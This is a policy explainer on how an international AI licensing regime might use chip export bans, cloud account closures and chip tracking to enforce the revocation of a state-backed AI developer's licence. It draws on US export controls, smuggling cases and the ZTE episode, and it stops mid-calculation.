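# Cutting off computing power to enforce the revocation of a state-backed AI developer's licence

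## What would it mean to cut an AI developer off from computing power?

A compute cutoff denies computing power, or "compute", to a company that develops artificial intelligence. An international regime that licenses the development of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) might use one to enforce its decision to revoke a company's licence. Normally the company's own government would carry out the decision, and could close the offices, seize the machines and prosecute the directors. But a government that funds, owns or shields the developer may ignore the decision, and the regime has no police of its own. The regime's other members would then have to withhold something that the developer needs and they control, such as compute.

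No international body issues operating licences to AI developers today, so no one has used a cutoff to enforce a revocation. Governments restrict the sale of AI chips for other reasons, and most of the evidence on how a cutoff might work comes from those restrictions.

### Why compute is the proposed lever

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are published anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. An AI chip, by contrast, is a physical object that two companies cannot use at the same time.

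Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, widely used AI chips from the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors can count chips and rate each by how many operations it performs per second. Only a few firms can make the chips, so few would have to refuse to supply them. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.

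That power to exclude is less useful against a state-backed developer. A cloud company can lock out a customer who rents its chips, but if the developer owns the chips and its government guards the building, the developer controls who uses them. Outsiders then control only what the developer still needs from them: new chips, spare parts and any permissions that the manufacturer has built into the hardware.

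Sastry and colleagues discuss withholding compute as a penalty for past violations, but they call the allocation of compute a blunt tool. They also say it would be less effective because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, some dangerous specialised models need little to begin with, and restrictions give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own chip industry.

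### Who controls the supply of chips

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most AI chips, and China's Huawei designs its own. Nvidia's chips provided over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

Most designers own no factories for the next step, fabrication, and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the advanced processes on which AI chips depend at about 90 percent. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for cars and appliances, was 72.5 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record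 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9 percent of that broader market and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4 percent.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, that all three makers are effectively sold out, and that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), China's CXMT held 9 percent of the market for DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026. That share covers all DRAM, most of it for ordinary computers and phones,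 so it is a poor guide to how much HBM CXMT can make. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging, which was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

TSMC and the memory makers depend in turn on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells it. James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that China had an EUV prototype by August 2026, but that the prototype had produced no chips. Chinese manufacturers have made more progress with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology, though The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) describes the first domestic machines as still well behind ASML's.

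Finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work together. A few of the largest developers own their data centres, but most rent computing power from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business outside China.

A handful of governments therefore have authority over the firms that matter. The United States has authority over most chip design, Micron and the big cloud companies; Taiwan over TSMC; South Korea over the other two memory makers; and the Netherlands over ASML. Aarne and Petrie (2025) observe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that no single state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Every state is therefore exposed to a cutoff in principle, though a state that wants to impose one cannot be sure of succeeding without help from the others.

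### New chips and installed chips

A cutoff can target the supply of new chips or the chips already in data centres. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and ending sales would not switch those off. But the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that pace continues, the world's total capacity will eventually double about every nine months too, and a developer that keeps its chips but receives no more will then see its share of the total halve in the same time.

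A developer that can't add computing power but keeps its installed chips falls behind its rivals, though it can still do everything it could do before. Whether that is enough depends on why the regime revoked the operating licence. Cutting off new compute may be enough if the worry is what the developer might build in two years with far more of it. If the developer's present work is the danger, the regime also has to stop it from using the chips it already has.

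How quickly an order cuts off new chips depends on where in the supply chain it applies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. An order that reached only the fabrication plant would leave nearly four months' worth of chips on their way to the buyer, while an order to the exporter could hold the next shipment.

### How chips turn into a trained model

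The compute that goes into training a model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The result is a count of arithmetic operations, which engineers call FLOP (floating-point operations). Peak speed is the most operations that one chip can perform in a second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOPS, with a capital S, for this rate, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the speed in trillions by the number of bits and comes to about 15,800 for the H100.

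No cluster reaches its peak for long, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The third term is the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve, and the fourth is the length of the training run in seconds.

If the same cluster of 20,000 H100s achieves 40 percent of peak, it performs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as a typical ceiling in regulatory proposals, and the cluster would pass it in about 15 days.

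Since the terms multiply, a developer can offset a loss in one with a gain in another. The 90-day run takes 180 days with half the chips and almost 25 years with a hundredth of them. A partial cutoff therefore delays a model, and only a nearly complete cutoff makes it impractical to train. Better algorithms shorten the delay because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability.

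Developers also need chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Running one copy takes far less compute than training, perhaps a few dozen chips by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues. But serving millions of users takes many copies, and most AI compute goes to inference. At Google, inference accounted for about 60 percent of the energy used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

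This split gives a developer room to lose chips without cutting back on training. Suppose it uses 60 percent of its chips for inference and 40 percent for training, and a cutoff takes away half of its chips. If it stopped serving customers, it could use all the remaining chips for training, which would be 50 percent of the original total instead of 40. Not every inference chip is suited to training, and the developer would lose its revenue, but a government that backs it can replace that money.

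The regime must also specify which activity it is meant to stop. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat limits on training and inference as separate capacities. They argue that governments would need to concentrate on inference where a dangerous model already exists.

### Four means and four tests

The other members of the regime could cut off compute by four means:

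- Stopping chip sales. Governments refuse the export licences that sellers need to ship chips to the developer.
- Closing cloud access. Companies that rent out compute shut the developer's accounts.
- Ending maintenance. Manufacturers withhold repairs, spare parts and software updates, so that installed chips gradually drop out of use.
- Withholding chip licences. Chips built to need a signed digital file for each set amount of work stop when no new file arrives.

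An operating licence thus covers a company, an export licence a shipment and a chip licence a single chip.

Each method can be judged by its speed, completeness and duration. Speed is how soon after the decision the developer loses compute. Completeness is the share of its compute that it loses, after allowing for chips that it smuggles in, rents under another name or buys at home. Duration is how long the loss lasts before the developer or its government finds a substitute.

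The remaining test is whether the other states can lift the cutoff once the developer complies. A penalty gives a developer a reason to obey only if obeying ends it. Cloud providers can reopen accounts in a day, but some effects of a cutoff may be permanent. A state that has responded by building its own chip plants is unlikely to close them when foreign sales resume, so it will have less to fear from another cutoff.

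### Three kinds of backing state

The same cutoff would work very differently against different governments. An importing state, such as a Gulf state that pays for large data centres but makes no advanced chips, buys all its AI chips abroad. The United States already requires export licences for advanced chips bound for most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, so it has a legal means of stopping sales to such a state. But stopping sales would not remove the chips the state has already bought.

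A partly self-sufficient state makes some of its own chips. China is the only clear case, with Huawei's designs, a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's and about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025. Foreign suppliers could reduce its compute a good deal, but not to zero.

The United States is the main supplier of AI chips to the rest of the world. If it shielded a developer, the government with the most control over those chips would be on the developer's side. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to make chips, memory or chipmaking machines for American firms. But this would cut off only the supply of new chips, and it would affect developers all over the world, since they buy chips from the same American designers and Taiwanese plants.

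### What people have proposed and what is in force

Proposals to enforce AI agreements by controlling access to computing power come mainly from researchers and campaign groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose combining export controls, production limits and chip licences into a global "pause button" for large training runs. They do not assume that the political will or the technology is ready.

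Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, review several other plans. *A Narrow Path* (2024) includes a licensing regime based on compute thresholds and an international treaty. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) relies on limits built into hardware, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines export controls with threats of sabotage between states. Barnett and colleagues add their own plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They judge that governments could track chip shipments with existing technology, but they give controls built into the chips a low readiness rating, which they use for methods that lack even working prototypes.

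In one version of chip licensing that Aarne and Petrie describe, each chip needs a signed licence from the government of the country where it operates. This could restrain a private company, but a state-backed developer would keep receiving licences from the government that protects it, so someone else would have to issue them.

None of these schemes is in force, but governments do operate export controls, and the most extensive are American. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. On 16 November 2026 it released a rule on remote access, due to take effect on publication three days later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters will need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if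 they know that it provides more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, to a company based in one of those countries or Macau. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed. It covers companies from 22 countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

The United States adopted these controls on its own, and they depend largely on where a company or its parent is headquartered. To enforce the revocation of an operating licence, several governments would have to jointly apply similar tools to one company, based on how it develops AI.

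## Can the sale of advanced chips be stopped, and stay stopped?

The American restrictions on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are the closest precedent for a sales ban on a state-backed developer. The comparison is imperfect, because Washington wanted to slow a whole country and set no conditions that a single company could meet to end the ban.

### How a sales ban works in law

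The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, including powerful AI chips, and companies need a licence to ship them to restricted countries. BIS judges applications under a published policy, which may be a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses almost all of them, or "case-by-case review", meaning that it considers each on its merits. BIS can therefore reopen a market by changing the review policy, even if the chips stay on the list. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without any input from Congress.

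A rule for a whole country would be too broad a way to punish one developer. BIS can instead put a foreign company on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling to it, often even for ordinary goods that would otherwise need none. A denial order is harsher because it forbids anyone to supply the named company with any item that falls under US export law.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign-made item as American if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses some American machines in its plants, so it needs a US licence to sell an advanced chip to a barred Chinese buyer, although neither company is American. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of US parts.

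The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 percent the next year, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business under pressure from the sanctions.

These rules bind the suppliers. BIS can't make a Chinese developer do anything, but it can fine an exporter and refer it for prosecution. A company such as TSMC has too much business with American firms to ignore BIS. If Taiwan and South Korea belonged to the regime that revoked the operating licence, each could refuse export licences under its own law, and the regime would depend less on the reach of US law.

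### The H200 reversals

The first US limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia kept the computing speed of its H100, slowed the links, and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the H800 by dropping the test of link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance. In April 2025 the Trump administration required export licences for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it announced that it would grant them.

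A larger concession followed in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says the rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

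The rule requires an exporter to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that the total computing power it sends there will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will keep military users from renting the chips. Every shipment has to pass through an independent laboratory in the United States, and because the chips enter the country, they are subject to a 25 percent tariff. ArentFox Schiff suggests that the tariff may be a way for the government to collect its share, since US law forbids it to charge for export licences.

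In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that BIS could enforce the conditions after delivery. A buyer in China can pass chips on or use a shell company to hide its identity, and American officials have little power to inspect. They cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own plants were likely to make in 2026.

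BIS approved applications on nearly that scale. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report, based on licensing records, that it had cleared almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies.

None of those chips had shipped by then, partly because Beijing was itself restricting imports. Shipments were still minimal in July, and in August Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero. Sales then picked up. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about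 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason. The Chinese sales had been a small part of Nvidia's business. Its results for the quarter show $107.6 billion of data centre revenue, 45 times what those sales brought in.

The H200 episode is therefore weak evidence that US controls kept chips out of China, because for most of 2026 Washington was willing to allow the sales and the chips still did not arrive. It is better evidence of how easily a government can reverse a ban that depends on its own review policy. The same administration did keep one limit in place throughout by not approving Nvidia's request to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips.

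### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China illegally. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would fill seven of the 20,000-chip clusters described earlier. The licences that BIS approved by May 2026 covered more than six times as many chips.

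Prosecutions give firmer figures for single schemes. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that the accused set up dummy machines for inspectors to find. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including the server around it, that would buy about 50,000 chips. These are allegations, and Super Micro is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Nvidia denies having known of the scheme, and that two senators asked the Commerce Department to consider suspending all active export licences for Nvidia's advanced chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

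Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how long enforcement can take. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. How much of that equipment went to China, if any, is not public. Lau and colleagues, citing later Times reporting, write that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about a year after the handover.

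A buyer can also deceive the factory. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports from government sources that TSMC made more than two million AI processors for Huawei, which had ordered them through shell companies. TSMC had stopped dealing with Huawei years earlier and did not know who the customer was. If the figure is right, Huawei got many more processors through this one deception than smugglers probably carried into China in 2024. However, each was less powerful than an H100, and Huawei still had to find memory for them.

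An enforcement regime would need to catch most of this smuggling to stop one developer from training. Smuggling at the median estimate would add little to the total compute of a country the size of China, but one developer could keep training large models if the government sent it all the smuggled chips.

### The overseas gap, and chips already sold

From May 2025 to May 2026, some Chinese companies may have obtained the chips without smuggling. Since November 2023, US rules had required an export licence for advanced chips sold to any company headquartered in China, wherever it used them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was broader and set licensing requirements for most of the world. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, it did not make clear that the older requirement still applied. Suppliers could conclude that a Chinese company's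 subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips without a licence.

BIS published guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that the licence requirement had been in force all along. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) repeats a Reuters report in which a person in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold through the gap. The estimate comes from a single anonymous source, but it is as large as the highest estimates of smuggling in 2024. Nvidia said that the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter.

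Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the guidance did not fix another weakness. Foundries such as TSMC no longer have to make extra checks on whether a customer is a front for a Chinese company, even though Huawei had used such a front.

The guidance also let data centres go on using, storing and servicing chips that had arrived without a licence. US export regulations normally forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so BIS chose not to use a power it already had. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, criticises the decision in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) and wants the Commerce Department to start withdrawing access to the chips.

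The department could probably get the chips switched off in Malaysia, where the data centre's owner may want to buy from American suppliers again and the local government has no stake in the Chinese tenant. In China, no one would carry out such an order.

### What location tracking can reveal

American officials have begun looking for ways to track chips after they are sold. Nvidia already has software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. A data centre operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and errors. In its technical description of the service, Nvidia calls the program read-only, meaning it can't change how the servers are set up.

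The time a message takes to reach a chip and return limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way, so the chip must be within that distance. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer than it is, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one beside a server in Kuala Lumpur.

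Checking a chip's location this way works only if the reply comes from that chip. Nvidia's newer chips can sign their messages with a key stored in the hardware, a process called attestation. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but can't verify them by attestation. Even when the reply is genuine, the location is approximate. Tang and Tran report that early versions place a chip to within a few hundred miles, which leaves doubt near a border. They see the main use as helping inspectors decide where to look first, for instance when a chip stops replying or appears in the wrong country.

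Nvidia first offered the software as an option. On 30 November 2026 it announced that the software would be mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person and that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

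The software can't switch a chip off. Nvidia wrote when announcing it that its chips have no kill switches or tracking hardware, and TechSpot adds that the company has no technical means of deactivating a chip that ends up in a forbidden region. Tracking would help the regime find the resellers who supply a banned developer, which would make later sales harder. It would do little about chips that have already arrived, because the developer's government would be unlikely to hide that it had them and could tell the operator to remove the software.

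### The bills before Congress

Congress is trying to make the ban harder to reverse. In December 2026 it was preparing to add the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that it has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in Business Standard that the last committee chairman whose agreement the sponsors needed gave it on 3 December. Congress had neither released nor passed the final bill when she wrote, so neither measure was yet law. A third bill, the Match Act, deals with chipmaking equipment.

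The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on the most advanced chips into law. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Senate's July version would prohibit exports to "countries of concern" for 18 months and end blanket approvals. Before licensing less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would also have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised users rent the chips. Reports differ on how long the ban in the final bill would last. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the revised text as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months for chips of Blackwell standard.

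The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia adopted a form of it days before the committee chairman gave his agreement.

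Whether the bills become law depends on politics as much as on their merits. Nvidia, backed by the White House, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill. Such measures regained momentum in November after the press linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House had by then helped word the bills but had not endorsed them. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would sign them as part of a defence bill because he wants the military spending.

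A ban in statute would last longer than one in BIS policy, because a president could not end it by changing how officials review applications. But this could be a drawback in enforcing the revocation of an operating licence. If the developer gave in, the regime would need to restore its access to chips quickly, and Congress might be unwilling to lift a ban it had imposed for other reasons. Both bills are also aimed mainly at countries, so a regime that wanted to punish one developer would still need something like the Entity List.

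### ZTE in 2018

The United States once came close to shutting down a large state-linked technology company by cutting off its supplies. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had about 75,000 employees, and state enterprises owned part of its largest shareholder. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran. BIS suspended a seven-year denial order on condition of good conduct. In April 2018 BIS put the order into effect after finding that ZTE had lied about punishing the staff responsible, some of whom had received full bonuses.

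ZTE relied on American suppliers for important parts, including Qualcomm's phone processors, and could not replace them quickly. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

Four days later Trump wrote that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business "fast", because too many people in China had lost their jobs. The two governments were negotiating over trade at the time. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept US-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. The Senate passed a version of that year's defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress removed the provision from the final text. BIS lifted the order on 13 July, three months after imposing it.

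The cutoff partly succeeded, in that ZTE accepted terms that few companies would agree to freely and recovered its supplies when it did. But before ZTE had conceded anything, the president announced that he wanted to rescue it, for reasons that had little to do with whether it had reformed. A developer in the same position would have reason to hold out and wait for its government to negotiate.

An AI developer would also feel a cutoff more slowly than ZTE did. ZTE needed a steady supply of parts to make its products, so its factories stopped when deliveries stopped. A developer that already owned its chips could keep operating and would lose only the ability to grow. Its managers would have no idle factory to show their government how urgent the problem was.

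### China's hold on rare earths

China had few ways to retaliate over ZTE that it was willing to use. It has since found a strong one in rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, aircraft and guided weapons. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, and new refineries elsewhere take years to build.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. When the United States agreed that summer to allow sales of the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips had been part of the agreement on magnets.

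The dispute resumed in the autumn. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which would have made it harder for them to buy through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider controls that in effect copied the foreign direct product rule. They covered foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and required special review for uses in advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended its October measures and the United States suspended its ownership rule, both for a year.

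Twice in 2025, the United States gave up or suspended an export control as part of a settlement that brought it rare earths. The negotiations also covered tariffs and other disputes, so the rare earths may not have decided the outcome by themselves. But they mean that a chip ban now puts more than chip sales at risk. Nvidia can do without its sales to China, as its results for October show. Carmakers and arms manufacturers need magnets made from rare earths and gain nothing from a chip ban, and their governments have to listen to them too.

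### Would a stricter ban have held?

Supporters of export controls argue that the ban worked where officials enforced it, and much of the record supports them. ZTE stopped operating, and Huawei lost the supplier that made its best chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. FDD cites procurement documents in which the Chinese military kept seeking Nvidia chips while it ran a growing share of Huawei processors, and takes this as a sign that the domestic chips weren't good enough. On this view, the leaks came from avoidable government mistakes, such as the year of confusion over foreign subsidiaries.

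Better enforcement would certainly have stopped some of those chips. But training a large model would become impractical only if nearly all of them were stopped, and better enforcement probably would not have achieved that. TSMC had strong reasons to avoid Huawei and was deceived anyway. When BIS has closed one route, buyers have moved to another, including the rented data centres that its November 2026 rule addresses. A well-enforced ban could make new chips scarce and expensive for a state-backed developer, but its government can pay the higher price.

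Critics reply that the United States could not have kept up a strict ban for long. The denial order against ZTE lasted three months, and so did the halt in sales of the H20. BIS then approved hundreds of thousands of H200s, a much stronger chip, for sale to China. But the United States has never licensed Blackwell chips for sale there, despite Nvidia's requests and the truce over rare earths. Allowing sales of older chips while withholding the best ones is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it would not be enough to enforce the revocation of a developer's licence, because the older chips can train dangerous models too.

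A coalition might keep a ban in place longer than the United States did alone, since no single president could end it. But China would have more governments to press, and some of them, such as Japan and South Korea, depend heavily on Chinese minerals. A Gulf state that imports chips has no comparable leverage over the chipmaking countries, though it could threaten to withdraw its investments. A sales ban would be most likely to work against such a state, provided that China did not supply the chips instead.

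## Can rented computing power be switched off?

A developer that cannot buy chips can often rent them. A cloud company keeps the chips in its own data centre, and the customer sends work to them over the internet. US export controls were written for goods and for a long time did not cover renting, so Tang and Tran describe it as the easiest option for companies that the controls bar from buying chips.

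Closing a cloud account is the fastest of the four means of cutting off compute. The provider's systems check the customer's credentials whenever the customer's staff or programs connect. An administrator can end the work within minutes by cancelling those credentials and stopping the customer's machines, without entering a building or recovering a chip. The provider also holds any data the customer has stored with it, including checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save so they can resume after a fault.

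Advance notice would reduce that advantage. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the developer could copy it elsewhere in about half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. To prevent this, the provider would have to close the account before the developer learned of the decision.

This speed is no help if the developer owns its chips or rents them from a company that its own government controls.

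### What Chinese developers rent abroad

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, describes several large rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. As of May 2026, Tan considered such rentals legal.

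Estimates of how much computing power China rents in total are rougher. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. This would add about 60 percent to the advanced compute that China has from other sources. If those figures are right, closing every account would remove about three-eighths of China's total advanced compute. A single developer could lose a much larger or smaller share, depending on how much of its compute it rents.

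### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is Washington's main attempt to control the rental of computing power abroad. It allows rentals but requires suppliers to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once a foreign data centre provides companies from restricted countries with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100 chips or 334 B200s would exceed the threshold.

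An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that these are sites whose digital connection lets them share work as a single system.

BIS also traces ownership to the ultimate parent company, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese developer counts as Chinese. Chip sellers must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide this information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt.

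A barred developer might ask a company in another country to rent the chips and do the training. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when the customer trains models for a barred company, takes part in training them or supplies that company with models.

If a data centre starts renting its existing chips to a barred company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres abroad run by American companies are not exempt. Suppliers must warn buyers about the requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

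Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to most direct sales to China, so it could let large rentals continue.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must report the arrangement, and a system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exception seems to free operators serving recommender systems from the licence requirement, but the introduction to the rule says they need a licence after 90 days.

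The exception also depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is hard for an outsider to verify because the same machines can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical means.

The rule leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. It also leaves out developers from most Gulf states, which are not among the restricted countries. To enforce a revocation, a licensing regime would need to close both gaps and set no minimum amount of compute.

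### What 12 million TPP can train

The formula for training compute shows what a developer can do at the threshold. If 758 H100s achieve 40 percent of their peak of 990 trillion operations per second for 90 days, the total is:

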